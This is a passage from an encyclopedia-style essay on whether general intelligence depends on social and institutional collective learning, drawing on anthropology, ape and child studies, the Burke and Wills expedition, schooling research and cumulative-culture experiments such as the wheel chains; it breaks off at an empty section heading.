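# Does general intelligence depend on social and institutional collective learning?

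## What the question asks

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across a very wide range of tasks. Humans are the usual example, but they learn most of what they can do from other people, and the hardest things they have done took many people, often over many generations. Anthropologists, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether intelligence this broad always depends on a society, or whether humans need one only because of the kind of animal they are.

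An electric toaster illustrates the scale. Thomas Thwaites, a design student at the Royal College of Art in London, bought one for £3.94 and took it apart. He found 404 parts and at least 36 materials, according to The Independent's *How to make a toaster*. He then tried to build one from raw materials by himself, travelling to mines around Britain and smelting iron ore in a microwave oven. He spent nine months and £1187.54 on the project, according to Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites*. He had no insulation for the wires, so he wore rubber shoes to switch the toaster on. The bread got warm, but the element glowed red for a moment and then melted, he told Marketplace (2011).

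Even this overstates what one person can do, because Thwaites learned smelting from a 15th-century book, and other people had dug the mines and built the microwave. Read (1958) had made a similar point about a simpler object in *I, Pencil*. He traced a pencil's cedar to California and Oregon, its graphite to Ceylon and its clay to Mississippi, and concluded that nobody on earth knows how to make one. Read ran a free-market foundation and wrote the essay as an argument against central direction of the economy. His "millions" of contributors include the people who grew the loggers' coffee. A stricter count would be much smaller, but still far more than one.

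People think they understand the things around them, such as toasters, better than they do. Psychologists call this the "illusion of explanatory depth", and *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* extends the point to most of what people deal with.

### Terms

Psychologists who design mental tests have long used "general intelligence" for whatever leads people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others. AI researchers have argued over the same phrase largely without consulting that work, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out. An exception is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which takes ten broad abilities, among them reasoning, memory and visual processing, from a leading psychological theory of intelligence and tests AI systems on each. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient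 in its thinking as a well-educated adult. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using humans as the standard, because human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. The looser definition, breadth of learning and problem-solving, avoids part of this dispute and leaves open whether a person, a machine or a group has the ability.

Social learning is learning from other agents, by watching, copying, being taught or reading, rather than by one's own trial and error. It is common in nature. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (Whiten, Biro and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence of traditions that spread this way in mammals, birds, reptiles and fishes, and perhaps in insects.

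Cumulative culture is rarer. In the strict sense, the term covers knowledge and techniques that people have improved over generations until no one person could have invented them alone. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) sets a looser minimum: an individual or group changes a behaviour, others learn the change, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats. Many researchers also require a result that no single person could have invented. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but no meerkat then improves on the habit, so the cycle never repeats. The cycle did repeat in homing pigeons when experimenters flew them in pairs and kept replacing the more experienced bird with a naive one. Over five such "generations", the routes home became shorter than those of lone birds or unchanging pairs. The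 pigeons could improve only their route, and only until it was the best possible. Toasters and pencils have no such limit, and the strict sense of the term suits them better.

An institution is a set of roles and rules that outlasts the people in it, such as a school, court, market or scientific journal. A supreme court, for example, remains the same court when a new judge joins. The roles also depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* notes that someone in one role often cannot do the job, or can do it only with great difficulty, unless people in other roles do theirs.

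Collective learning is the process by which a group produces, checks, stores and passes on knowledge. Some writers, such as Mesoudi and Thornton, use the phrase more narrowly to mean new behaviour that arises when members of a group interact, which covers only the producing part. In the wider sense, journal referees and librarians also take part in collective learning, even if they discover nothing themselves.

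A language model is an AI system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions, using a very large body of examples. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of GPT-3, whose training text contained more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person would have to talk without a break for about 5,000 years to say that much. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, often with tools and sometimes alongside other agents.

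Human-level AI means AI that matches one capable person. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that they do not mean the combined knowledge and skills of all educated people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) informally describes superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans. The usual scale of machine intelligence therefore compares AI first with a person and then with an institution, and the gap between the two depends a good deal on how much an organisation adds to the abilities of the people in it.

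### Three claims

"Intelligence depends on collective learning" can mean several things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

- The development claim: what one individual can do depends on what it learned from others.
- The achievement claim: the hardest achievements need many agents working over a long time.
- The definition claim: general intelligence is itself a property of groups and not of individuals.

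Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, and Michael Muthukrishna, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, are the best-known defenders of the development and achievement claims, which they treat separately. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) make the achievement claim in *Innovation in the collective brain*, where they write that no human alive could recreate their world in a single lifetime. "Collective brain" is their name for a population whose linked members together produce innovations. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) make the development claim in *What Makes Us Smart?*, where they argue that individuals owe their own problem-solving ability to tools for thought that earlier people developed, such as counting systems and fractions.

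Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the other. The meerkat pup would probably not be eating eggs without its elders, so the development claim is true for that skill, but the skill did not take many animals or a long time to produce. An experiment with sticklebacks, small freshwater fish, shows something like the reverse. The fish had to find a food patch and then swim through a small hole to reach the food. Experimenters gave some fish experience of the route and others experience of the hole. Whiten and colleagues report that shoals with both kinds of experience got more of their members into the feeder, and sooner, than shoals with one kind or none. The task is far simpler than developing a vaccine, and the mixed shoals were better at it, not uniquely able to do it. Still, the experiment shows that a group can gain by pooling its members' knowledge even if they did not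 learn it from one another.

The achievement claim is hard to assess because it depends on how far back we count contributions. The online essay *Limits to Learning* treats Einstein as the person in whose brain several existing ideas happened to combine: Galileo's principle of relativity, Maxwell's equations, Riemannian geometry and the results of the Michelson–Morley experiment. If only that last step counts, the achievement was one man's, but the ideas he combined came from many people over three centuries. Henrich and Muthukrishna would count all of them. They point out that several people have often invented the same thing independently, as happened with calculus, the telephone and natural selection, which suggests that once the component ideas are available, somebody will combine them. This is good evidence that inventors need predecessors. It is weaker evidence that the work needs *many*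 agents, since nobody has been able to test whether one Einstein with a thousand years to spare could have done his predecessors' share as well.

A person can accept both of these claims and still reject the definition claim. An athlete's strength depends on food that others grew and on good coaching, and no athlete could build a cathedral alone, but strength is still a property of the athlete's body. Intelligence might likewise belong to the individual, or it might be more like an ant colony's route map, which belongs to the group. Ants mark their trails with some scents that last and others that fade quickly, which Whiten and colleagues describe as long-term and short-term memory for the whole colony. No ant carries that map, and no ant has to become cleverer for the colony to have it. The definition claim could therefore hold for some ability even where the development claim fails. A route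 map is not general intelligence, however, and formal measures of intelligence, which score how well an agent performs, cannot be used by themselves to determine whether the agent is the colony or the ant.

### Two senses of "depends"

If the development and achievement claims are both true of people, they might be true only of humans as they happened to evolve, or they might apply to any mind with limited memory, time and data.

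The theory behind the collective brain could support the narrower reading. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that natural selection enlarged the human brain, by some 56 billion neurons over about two million years, so that people could learn from others and pass knowledge on, rather than solve problems on their own. If they are right, we should expect people to do badly without a culture to learn from, and that failure would be weak evidence about a mind with a different history.

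Griffiths gives the most explicit account of how the two readings can have different answers. He starts from three human limits. People have little time to learn, each has a single brain of fixed capacity, and no one can copy one brain's contents into another. He sees teaching as a way to get the best material to learners who are short of time, and language as the closest people can get to copying. Institutions such as corporations and scientific journals let people accumulate results that no single life or brain could hold. Machines need not share these limits, because engineers can copy what one system has learned straight into another, and a single system can in principle control many bodies. Griffiths therefore expects AI systems to resemble humans in these respects where they face the same constraints, but thinks they may otherwise do without human-like teaching or language.

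*Limits to Learning* takes the wider reading. It argues that data limits every mind, whatever the mind is made of, and that the data needed for something new comes from trying things in the world and mostly failing. No individual can do enough of that alone, even over many lifetimes. The essay addresses an obvious counterexample, AlphaGo Zero, a program that played the board game Go against itself and within days surpassed what humans had learned over centuries. This was possible because a game with fixed rules provides practically unlimited practice, unlike the world at large.

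The two positions are closer than they look. A system could need data without needing other agents. One system with ten thousand bodies would still have to learn by trial and error, as the essay argues, but it would have no pupils to teach. Whether ten thousand linked copies are one learner or a society may be partly a matter of words, but the resources they would need in order to learn don't depend on what we call them.

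### What counts as investment

Investment here means all the resources, measured in money or otherwise, that a group devotes to helping its members know and do more than each could alone. The question is whether any general intelligence would require this investment, or whether humans need much of it because of their biology.

Collective learning takes energy and time. Brain tissue takes a lot of energy to grow and run, and Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that our ancestors could support more of it only because tools, know-how and cooking gave them richer food. Those brains in turn held the knowledge of how to get the food. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, Henrich connects the long human childhood with how much inherited knowledge a person has to absorb while the brain is still easy to rewire. Teachers give up time they could have used for something else. Specialists have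 to rely on other people for nearly everything outside their specialty, and someone has to coordinate the exchange.

The need to maintain knowledge is easier to overlook. Knowledge disappears if nobody practises or records it, and Henrich and Muthukrishna note that small populations are more likely to lose rare skills by chance. In some of the mathematical models that Mesoudi and Thornton review, learning takes more time or effort as culture accumulates, because each newcomer has more to learn, and this can slow further progress.

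Some of these burdens seem clearly biological. Henrich and Muthukrishna connect shorter pregnancies and longer childhoods with the difficulty of giving birth to a baby with a large brain, a problem no machine has. Others are harder to classify. Henrich and Muthukrishna also trace the division of knowledge among specialists to the point when there was too much for one brain to store. A mind with a larger memory would reach that point later, and might or might not escape it. Coordination may be difficult largely because human brains can't share their contents directly, but copies of an AI system that had different experiences would also have differences to reconcile. Machines have running costs of their own, too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. That spending could be the machine counterpart of childhood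 and schooling, or it could just be the price of computation, which a solitary learner would also have to pay.

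## What people can do without inherited knowledge

Testing the development claim directly would require raising children without other people to see what they became able to do, which would be unethical. Researchers instead study people who have inherited less knowledge than most adults, or knowledge unsuited to where they are. These include toddlers, stranded travellers, people whose language has no number words, and deaf people who learned their first language late.

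### Toddlers and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year and were years away from school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward or raking in food with a stick, and six concerned other minds, such as copying a solution or working out what someone was trying to do.

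| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

On average, the children did better than the apes only on the social tasks, and chimpanzees beat them on the stick task (74% to 23%). If humans just had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on every type of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that most of their other mental advantages come later, through using those skills. But the children also did better on the three causality tasks that required no active tool use, so humans may be especially good at understanding hidden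 causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, the primatologists de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) objected to the test conditions because each child had a parent close by, heard spoken instructions and was tested by a member of its own species, while the apes were alone, confined and facing a human. Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these differences would have hurt the apes on the physical tasks too. Only the human tester could explain a purely social deficit, they argued, and where possible they had chosen tasks on which apes had previously done about as well with humans as with other apes. The children were also shyer with the testers than the apes were. But Herrmann and colleagues conceded that apes, though they do learn from others, often prefer to solve a problem their own way. The 10% score may therefore partly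 measure how willing chimpanzees are to copy.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, also identify differences between the apes and children in age, recruitment and practice. Their complaint that only the apes sat behind barriers is wrong for Herrmann's study, which Haun (2016) singles out for using barriers with both groups. The difference in practice is more serious, because the children had spent their lives among people who point at things and most captive apes have not. In an earlier experiment on pointing, the two human-raised apes did about as well as the children.

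This objection weakens the claim that the children's social skill is innate, but it helps the claim about development, because it implies that people need practice with others even to become good at learning from them. The physical scores are harder to interpret. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a child's brain is still growing well after two and a half, so the later human lead could come from maturing as well as from culture. The battery may also be too coarse to detect some differences in ability, since *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test* found no general advantage for apes over monkeys, which have much smaller brains.

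### Burke and Wills

Henrich's favourite evidence is European explorers who starved where local people lived well. He told Harvard Magazine that such explorers often could not find food, travel or make clothes. The best-known example is Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills, whose story Philip Clarke tells in a chapter of the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *Published documents relating to the culture and language of Aboriginal people* (2023). The two men crossed Australia from south to north with two companions and no Aboriginal guide. In April 1861 the three survivors, Burke, Wills and John King, got back to Cooper Creek, in the central desert, with little food.

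The Yandruwandha people who lived there gave them fish and a bread made from nardoo, a small fern that grows on mudflats after rain. Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that deprives the body of vitamin B1. A long shortage leads to beriberi, which causes weakness and nerve damage and can be fatal.

Local people dealt with each part of the problem. The enzyme is most active in green plants, and they generally waited until the plants had died before picking the hard spore cases off the dry mud. They pounded the cases between two stones, a few at a time so that every one burst. They mixed the flour with a lot of water, which dilutes the enzyme or washes it away, according to the native plant society ANPSA. Then they ate the thin paste raw or baked it into cakes. The blog *dispatches from fern frontier* (2006) adds that they spooned up the paste with a mussel shell, since a leaf might have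 given the enzyme something to react with. The recipe varied, and one 19th-century observer in Queensland described only pounding, kneading and baking. Friends of the ANBG's *Burke, Wills and Nardoo* credits both the processing and the varied diet of the Yandruwandha with keeping them healthy.

The explorers had eaten the bread but had not seen the first steps in making it, and Wills went looking for a nardoo tree. On 17 May King noticed the spore cases on the ground, and the men were delighted, believing they could now support themselves until help came. They took a pounding stone from an empty shelter and lived mainly on nardoo from then on. They copied the gathering and pounding but apparently left out the water. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* attributes their loss of vitamin B1 to "untreated" nardoo. That omission is partly inferred from their symptoms, because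 the journal entries Clarke quotes mention pounding but give no recipe.

By mid-June Wills was ill and wondering whether to eat less nardoo and chew tobacco to dull his appetite. On 29 June he wrote that "starvation on nardoo is by no means very unpleasant, but for the weakness". He and Burke died soon afterwards. King joined a Yandruwandha band, whose women gave him nardoo every day. He was still alive when a relief party arrived in September, though his nerves never recovered.

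Bad preparation was only one of the causes. The men were worn out before they ate any nardoo, and Burke once angrily refused a gift of fish and had King fire his revolver. Nobody in 1861 knew what a vitamin was, so even the cooks who made nardoo safe could not have explained the chemistry, but a practice can improve over generations without anyone understanding why it works.

### Number words and late first languages

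If Henrich and Muthukrishna are right about tools for thought, learning to count should change how people think, as well as giving them steps to follow as a recipe does.

The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, asked them to lay out as many objects as an experimenter had. They were accurate when they could pair the objects off by eye, but only roughly right for larger sets when the experimenter hid the objects or dropped them one by one into a can. Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012), in *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, got the same kind of error from English speakers by keeping them busy with speech so they could not count under their breath. The Pirahã evidently have the same sense of quantity as anyone else but lack a tool for holding an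 exact number in mind.

In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011) tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua who communicated with gestures of their own and had never learned a conventional language. These adults had jobs and handled money among neighbours who counted, so they had a use for exact numbers. They still could not reliably match sets of more than three. People seem to need someone to pass on the counting routine to them, even if they live among others who count.

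Deaf pupils in Nicaragua created a new sign language after special schools opened there in the late 1970s. The first pupils' version was sparse, and later pupils enriched it. In *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) used picture stories to test whether signers could predict what a person with a mistaken belief would do. Adults from the early group did badly, although they had more experience of life than the younger signers who passed. Two years later, the early signers who had learned more signs for thinking and knowing did better. The groups were small, but this improvement makes it less likely that a fixed disability explains the early signers' poor results.

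### What school adds

Schooling is the easiest part of this inheritance to measure, because it can be counted in years. Clever children tend to stay at school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would exaggerate the effect of school on intelligence. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) therefore pooled only studies that had a way to account for this, using 42 datasets that cover more than 600,000 people. IQ tests have an average of 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

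| Who researchers compared | IQ points per extra year of school |
|---|---|
| People with similar earlier test scores who then had more or less education | 1.2 |
| People who did and did not fall under a law that lengthened schooling | 2.1 |
| Children just old enough to start school and those just too young | 5.2 |

The largest figure, from the school-entry studies, is the least useful here because none of those studies followed the children into adulthood, and many of their tests covered material that schools teach directly. The gains in the first two rows are smaller but lasted for decades. We can't multiply them by twelve years of school, because no one has established whether gains from successive years add up. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also couldn't determine whether school improves a general ability or particular skills, since most of the studies used separate tests.

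They also compared people who had more schooling with people who had less, rather than with people who had none. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, included children who had never been to school. Psychologists use "executive function" for the mental control that people need to switch between rules or hold information in mind, and usually treat it as universal. One standard task is to sort cards by colour and then by shape. Almost all the British children over five made the switch. Among children over ten in the Kunene region, on the border of Namibia and Angola, 7 of 20 who had no schooling kept sorting by the first rule, compared with 1 of 41 who went to a good school. In a memory task, 27 of 76 British children could repeat more than four words from a list, compared with 7 of 207 children in Kunene and rural Bolivia.

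Kroupin and colleagues, who include Henrich, do not conclude that the Kunene children are slow. Ten-year-olds there look after livestock and younger siblings, and children in Boston would do just as badly if they were asked to herd goats for a day. But the children who went to school may have differed from the others in ways besides schooling. Niebaum (2026), in *Standard EF tasks can still have predictive validity within diverse cultural contexts*, reanalysed the data and found that scores rose with age in every group outside Britain, with or without school. Among pupils, higher scores often went with better maths and reading, even after he allowed for years of schooling. The tasks therefore reflect real differences between children as well as exposure to classrooms. *School changes minds*, a meta-analysis of school-entry studies, found only a modest effect of schooling on executive function,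 so much of the gap between British and Kunene children may come from the rest of their upbringing.

### Learned ways of learning

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, goes further than Henrich. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that people get both knowledge and some of the mental mechanisms that process it from others. Reading is her clearest example. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a reading instinct, yet practised readers have a brain area that responds specially to written words. Heyes thinks that language, imitation and the ability to understand other minds develop in a similar way.

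A baby might learn to imitate a smile through ordinary learning by association. It has to connect the sight of a smile with the feeling of making one, even though it can't see its own face. When an adult smiles back or the baby looks in a mirror, it sees a smile while feeling itself make one, and with enough repetition it learns to associate the two. Genes contribute a friendly temperament, an interest in faces and voices, and a powerful general ability to learn and remember.

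On Heyes's account, the toddlers in Herrmann's experiment were good at copying because they'd had two and a half years of training. The experiment can't exclude that, since every child in it had grown up with people. Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016) followed 106 newborns for nine weeks and found no sign of imitation, which gives Heyes some support, although defenders of newborn imitation dispute their methods. Language is the hardest case for her, because the Nicaraguan pupils built a grammar that no adult had taught them, and it is difficult to see how they could have done that with general learning alone.

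### The cognitive niche

Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a much larger role. Henrich and Muthukrishna quote and dispute his claim that innovation happens when "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity".

Pinker makes the full argument in *The cognitive niche* (2010), whose title is a phrase from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Plants and animals protect themselves with speed, shells and poisons, which take many generations to evolve. A person can work out within a lifetime how to dig a trap, drive a herd over a cliff or soak the poison out of a root, which is too fast for the animals and plants to evolve new defenses. Reasoning about cause and effect is therefore a great advantage. Language and cooperation evolved alongside it, because people can share know-how without losing it. Pinker accepts that people learn from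 each other, but he thinks sharing became valuable because individuals kept working out things worth sharing.

Hunters who track animals are good evidence that people can work out things nobody has taught them. They infer from faint marks what an animal was, how tired it was and where it was heading, and they argue with each other about the evidence. Elders can teach the method, but they can't know in advance what a new trail will show. Apes are also evidence against crediting culture alone for human intelligence. People have raised several apes at home, and none learned to talk or read as a child does, though they had much the same opportunity.

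Twin studies also show that people differ in ability partly for genetic reasons. Identical twins have more similar scores than fraternal twins, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. Haworth, Wright and colleagues (2010) used this difference in 11,000 pairs from four countries to estimate how much of the variation in general cognitive ability was genetic. The share rose from 41% at age nine to 66% at seventeen, so years of similar schooling had not made genetic differences matter less.

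This is strong evidence that individual brains matter, but it does not measure how much anyone's abilities depend on culture. Heritability describes differences within a population, and almost everyone in these samples could talk, count and read. If nobody had taught any of them to count, some would still have scored higher than others for genetic reasons, but all of them would have been bad at arithmetic. Kroupin and colleagues make the same point about a cellist. A genetic disease can stop her playing Bach, but people still learn to play Bach from other people.

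### Did the explorers only lack local facts?

Someone who agrees with Pinker can say that Burke and Wills were intelligent and just didn't know the local facts. We can check this by looking at other Europeans who were in the same desert at about the same time.

Two messengers, Lyons and McPherson, got lost on their way to Burke with despatches. Their Aboriginal guide, Dick, left them with local people and went back for help, walking for the last eight days. For weeks the two men lived on a small daily ration of nardoo, and their rescuers found one of them apparently gathering it and the other baking cakes. Alfred Howitt's relief party of twelve, which found King, had two Aboriginal guides and deliberately ate wild greens. According to Clarke, the party largely escaped the illness that had struck Burke's men, although Howitt was also an experienced bushman and travelled in a mild season. These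 Europeans needed guides, hosts or the right food rather than a new way of thinking, so the reply is correct about the explorers' intelligence.

The Burke and Wills expedition gives less support to the view that human intelligence depends mainly on reasoning, because the explorers had reason to look for the missing facts and did not find them. They had about six weeks between discovering nardoo and Wills's last journal entry. The food filled them up, the harm came slowly, and exhaustion was an obvious explanation for their weakness. Wills did think about the problem, but the answer he came up with was tobacco. A group with healthy people to spare and several seasons to experiment might have discovered the value of washing the flour, as some earlier group presumably did.

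They lacked general skills as well as local facts. Guides knew their own country best, as Clarke says, but those who had grown up as hunter-gatherers had bush skills that were useful across the continent. Their inherited knowledge included a general method for living in dry country.

### Capacity and stock

The capacity to learn is different from the skills people have learned, and most of the evidence concerns one or the other. The explorers could learn but lacked the skills they needed, while an ape in a human home is surrounded by learned skills but can't pick up most of them. Twin studies mainly concern the capacity to learn. The development claim is mainly about learned skills, and it is well supported for counting and desert cooking.

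General intelligence is hard to separate completely from inherited knowledge, because some learned skills make further learning easier. Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi (2002), in *Linguistic ability and early language exposure*, compared deaf adults who had started learning American Sign Language at similar ages, well after early childhood. Some had been born hearing and had spoken English before they went deaf, while others had had almost no language before they learned to sign. The first group became good signers, but the second still struggled with complex sentences after many years of use. Going without a language in early childhood had apparently reduced their ability to learn one later.

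## How knowledge accumulates across generations

Nobody recorded how people began mixing nardoo flour with so much water, but someone must have started it, and others must have continued after that person died. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler case that researchers could follow from the beginning. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo washed the sand off a sweet potato in a stream. Within ten years the monkeys were washing potatoes in the sea between bites, possibly for the taste. By the 1980s some were stealing washed potatoes, and others were digging pools in quiet spots where thieves would not see them.

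The cycle that Mesoudi and Thornton describe can fail at any step. Someone may find a better way of doing something, by accident or on purpose, but nobody else may notice. Those who do notice may copy it badly, even when taught. They may drop it although it works, or keep it but never improve it. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) lists some social obstacles that researchers have proposed. For example, a group may ignore a low-status inventor, or its members may benefit from other people's skills without learning them.

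### The ratchet

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues introduced the term "cumulative culture" in 1993, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. They wanted to explain why human skills become more complex over generations while those of other animals apparently do not. Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, which turns forward but does not slip back. On his account, inventions move skills forward, and accurate imitation, language and teaching let people keep inventions that other animals would lose.

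Transmission fidelity is how completely a skill or idea survives being passed from one learner to the next. A small increase in fidelity can make a skill last much longer. If a skill survives each generation with probability *f*, and nobody reinvents it once it is lost, it lasts an average of 1 + *f* + *f*² + … = 1/(1 − *f*) generations. The last column below assumes that someone improves the skill once every 50 generations on average.

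| Chance of surviving each generation | Average lifetime in generations | Average number of improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 |

When *f* is 0.9, the group will usually lose the skill before anyone improves it, but at 0.99 it will improve the skill twice on average, and each improvement can build on the last. In real groups, *f* varies with how many people know the skill, among other things.

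Lewis and Laland simulated this process with a computer model. The simulated group starts with two simple skills out of a possible ten. At each step it invents another simple skill, combines two skills, modifies one or loses one. It tends to lose the less useful skills first. The researchers ran the model for 5,000 steps at a time and varied how often each event happened. When losses made up more than half of the events, culture did not accumulate, and the group sometimes had no skills left. Culture accumulated a little when losses made up exactly half of the events, and much more when they made up 40%.

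By itself, the loss rate accounted for 75% of the variation in how rich the culture became. Combination accounted for 30%, modification for about 10%, and invention from scratch had no measurable effect.

The threshold of one half is partly due to arithmetic, because every event except a loss adds a skill. Lewis and Laland therefore also let the four rates vary independently. Loss still had the largest effect, but modification then had a larger effect than combination. The result for invention from scratch is less informative, because the model does not allow anyone to invent a complex skill in a single step. Lewis and Laland also used the loss rate to represent fidelity and did not simulate copying. They noted that nobody had measured how faithfully different species pass on what they know.

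The model tracks skills rather than people, which matters for the achievement claim. A loss in the model could equally represent an expert dying without a pupil or one long-lived individual forgetting something. People need each other to accumulate knowledge partly because their knowledge is lost when they die. A single learner that neither died nor forgot could in principle go through the whole cycle alone.

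Learners do not always have to copy exactly. They can often work out how to make a simple object by looking at a finished one, which psychologists call emulation. In an experiment reported in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people made and improved baskets without teaching, although teaching helped. Preparing nardoo is harder to learn this way, because nobody can see from a finished cake how much water the cook used.

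### Paper planes and spaghetti towers

Psychologists can simulate generations within minutes by replacing the members of a group one at a time. In *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell and Millen (2008) asked people either to fold a paper plane that would fly as far as possible or to build the tallest tower they could from spaghetti and modelling clay. Each task had ten chains of ten people. Every two and a half minutes a new person joined, watched the others for five minutes, built for five minutes and left. People could talk while they worked, and the experimenters displayed the finished planes and towers with their scores.

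The first planes flew 2.3 metres on average, and the tenth flew 7.1 metres. The towers grew from 34 to 53 centimetres, but this gain is less certain because their heights varied so much. Designs from the same chain were more alike than designs from different chains, as we would expect if people were copying. Designs from different chains also became more alike over time, perhaps because only a few kinds of plane fly well.

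*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments like this, reports that chains are more likely to accumulate improvements when their members can teach or talk to each other. That fits Tomasello's theory. But Caldwell and Millen did not compare their chains with people who practised alone for as long. One person might have made a plane as good as the tenth in a chain, so the experiment meets the looser definition of cumulative culture but not the strict one.

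### The wheel experiments

Another experiment of this kind started a dispute about whether people need to understand a technology to improve it. In the experiment, a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes rolls down a one-metre track. The wheel goes faster if the weights are near the hub, which makes it easier to spin, or if they are placed so that it gets a good start. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of the experiment. Maxime Derex and colleagues ran the first in Lille in 2019.

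In Lille, 14 chains of five French students tried to make the wheel faster. Each student had five tries, and each one after the first saw the settings and speeds from the previous student's last two tries. The average speed on a student's last try rose from 124 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to 146 for the last, close to the maximum of about 154. The students then predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. Their scores barely changed along the chains, averaging 4.6 correct for the first students and 4.5 for the last.

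In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory for the next student. The theories made little difference to the speed, because most were wrong or covered only one of the two factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor tried a narrower range of wheels. They understood that factor better than students without a theory did, but the other factor worse.

Derex and colleagues concluded that a technology can get much better without anyone understanding it better, as long as people keep what works. One way this can happen, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is that people tend to copy whoever seems most successful. They don't need to know which part of that person's method caused the success.

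The psychologist François Osiurak is a leading critic of this view. In *The elephant in the room*, he and Reynaud argue that researchers have concentrated on social abilities, such as teaching and imitation, and neglected the ability to reason about physical objects, which they call technical reasoning. It lets people work out how an object will behave and apply what they learn to a new one. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak and colleagues repeated the wheel experiment with longer tests and found that understanding did improve along with speed.

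Högberg and colleagues then ran 18 five-person chains in Gothenburg, in which each person passed on a written theory. The theories became more accurate over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the test with pairs of wheels were not related to theory accuracy or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues argue that the test was a poor measure of understanding, because people had practised building wheels, not comparing pictures of them. The fifth generation wrote worse theories, probably because they knew nobody would read them.

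This is a good reason to doubt that the Lille students learned as little as their scores suggest. But we can't tell from the Gothenburg experiment whether the wheels would have improved without the theories, and half of the Lille chains did improve without them. Even the students in those chains had some idea of what to try. Olivier Morin, a researcher who was not involved, said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that "learners do not tinker at random," and the students had avoided settings that would have made both acceleration and speed worse. The Lille experiment therefore suggests that a technology can improve while people's understanding stays about the same, but not that people with no understanding could have improved it.

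### How far blind trial can go

People who think reasoning is essential can also argue that there are often too many possibilities to search by blind trial and error. The wheel has four weights with 12 positions each, which gives only 20,736 possible settings. A recipe with 20 steps and ten ways of doing each step has 10²⁰ possible versions. A billion people each trying one version a day would need more than 270 million years to try them all. If only one version worked, adding more people or generations would help little unless they had some idea where to look.

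The reply is that people rarely have to search through whole recipes. If improving each step brings some benefit by itself, a group can work on one step at a time and needs at most 200 trials. Selection can produce a good bow this way without anyone imagining it in advance. The process works badly when a step is useless without the others, or when its benefit comes so late that nobody connects it to the step. Pounding nardoo produces food the same day, but the benefit of washing out the enzyme takes weeks to appear.

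Reasoning could also help people copy. A learner who sees only part of a technique, or sees it done badly, may be able to work out what is missing. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* proposes that this is one way skills stay intact over generations. If so, some of the fidelity in copying comes from reasoning, so the two are not really rival explanations.

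Understanding also matters when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts that people can prepare manioc, a root crop, by following traditional steps whose purpose they do not understand. That works while conditions stay the same, but someone who has to use a different material, or adapt an old tool to a new task, will often need to know why the technique works.

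Copying and selection seem to be enough to refine a technique that already works, at least when each change has a visible effect. Reasoning probably matters more for finding changes worth trying and for adapting a technique to new conditions. Pinker's clever individuals can therefore still contribute a lot, but they can start from what earlier people worked out, and others can keep their discoveries without following their reasoning.

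### Bees and chimpanzees

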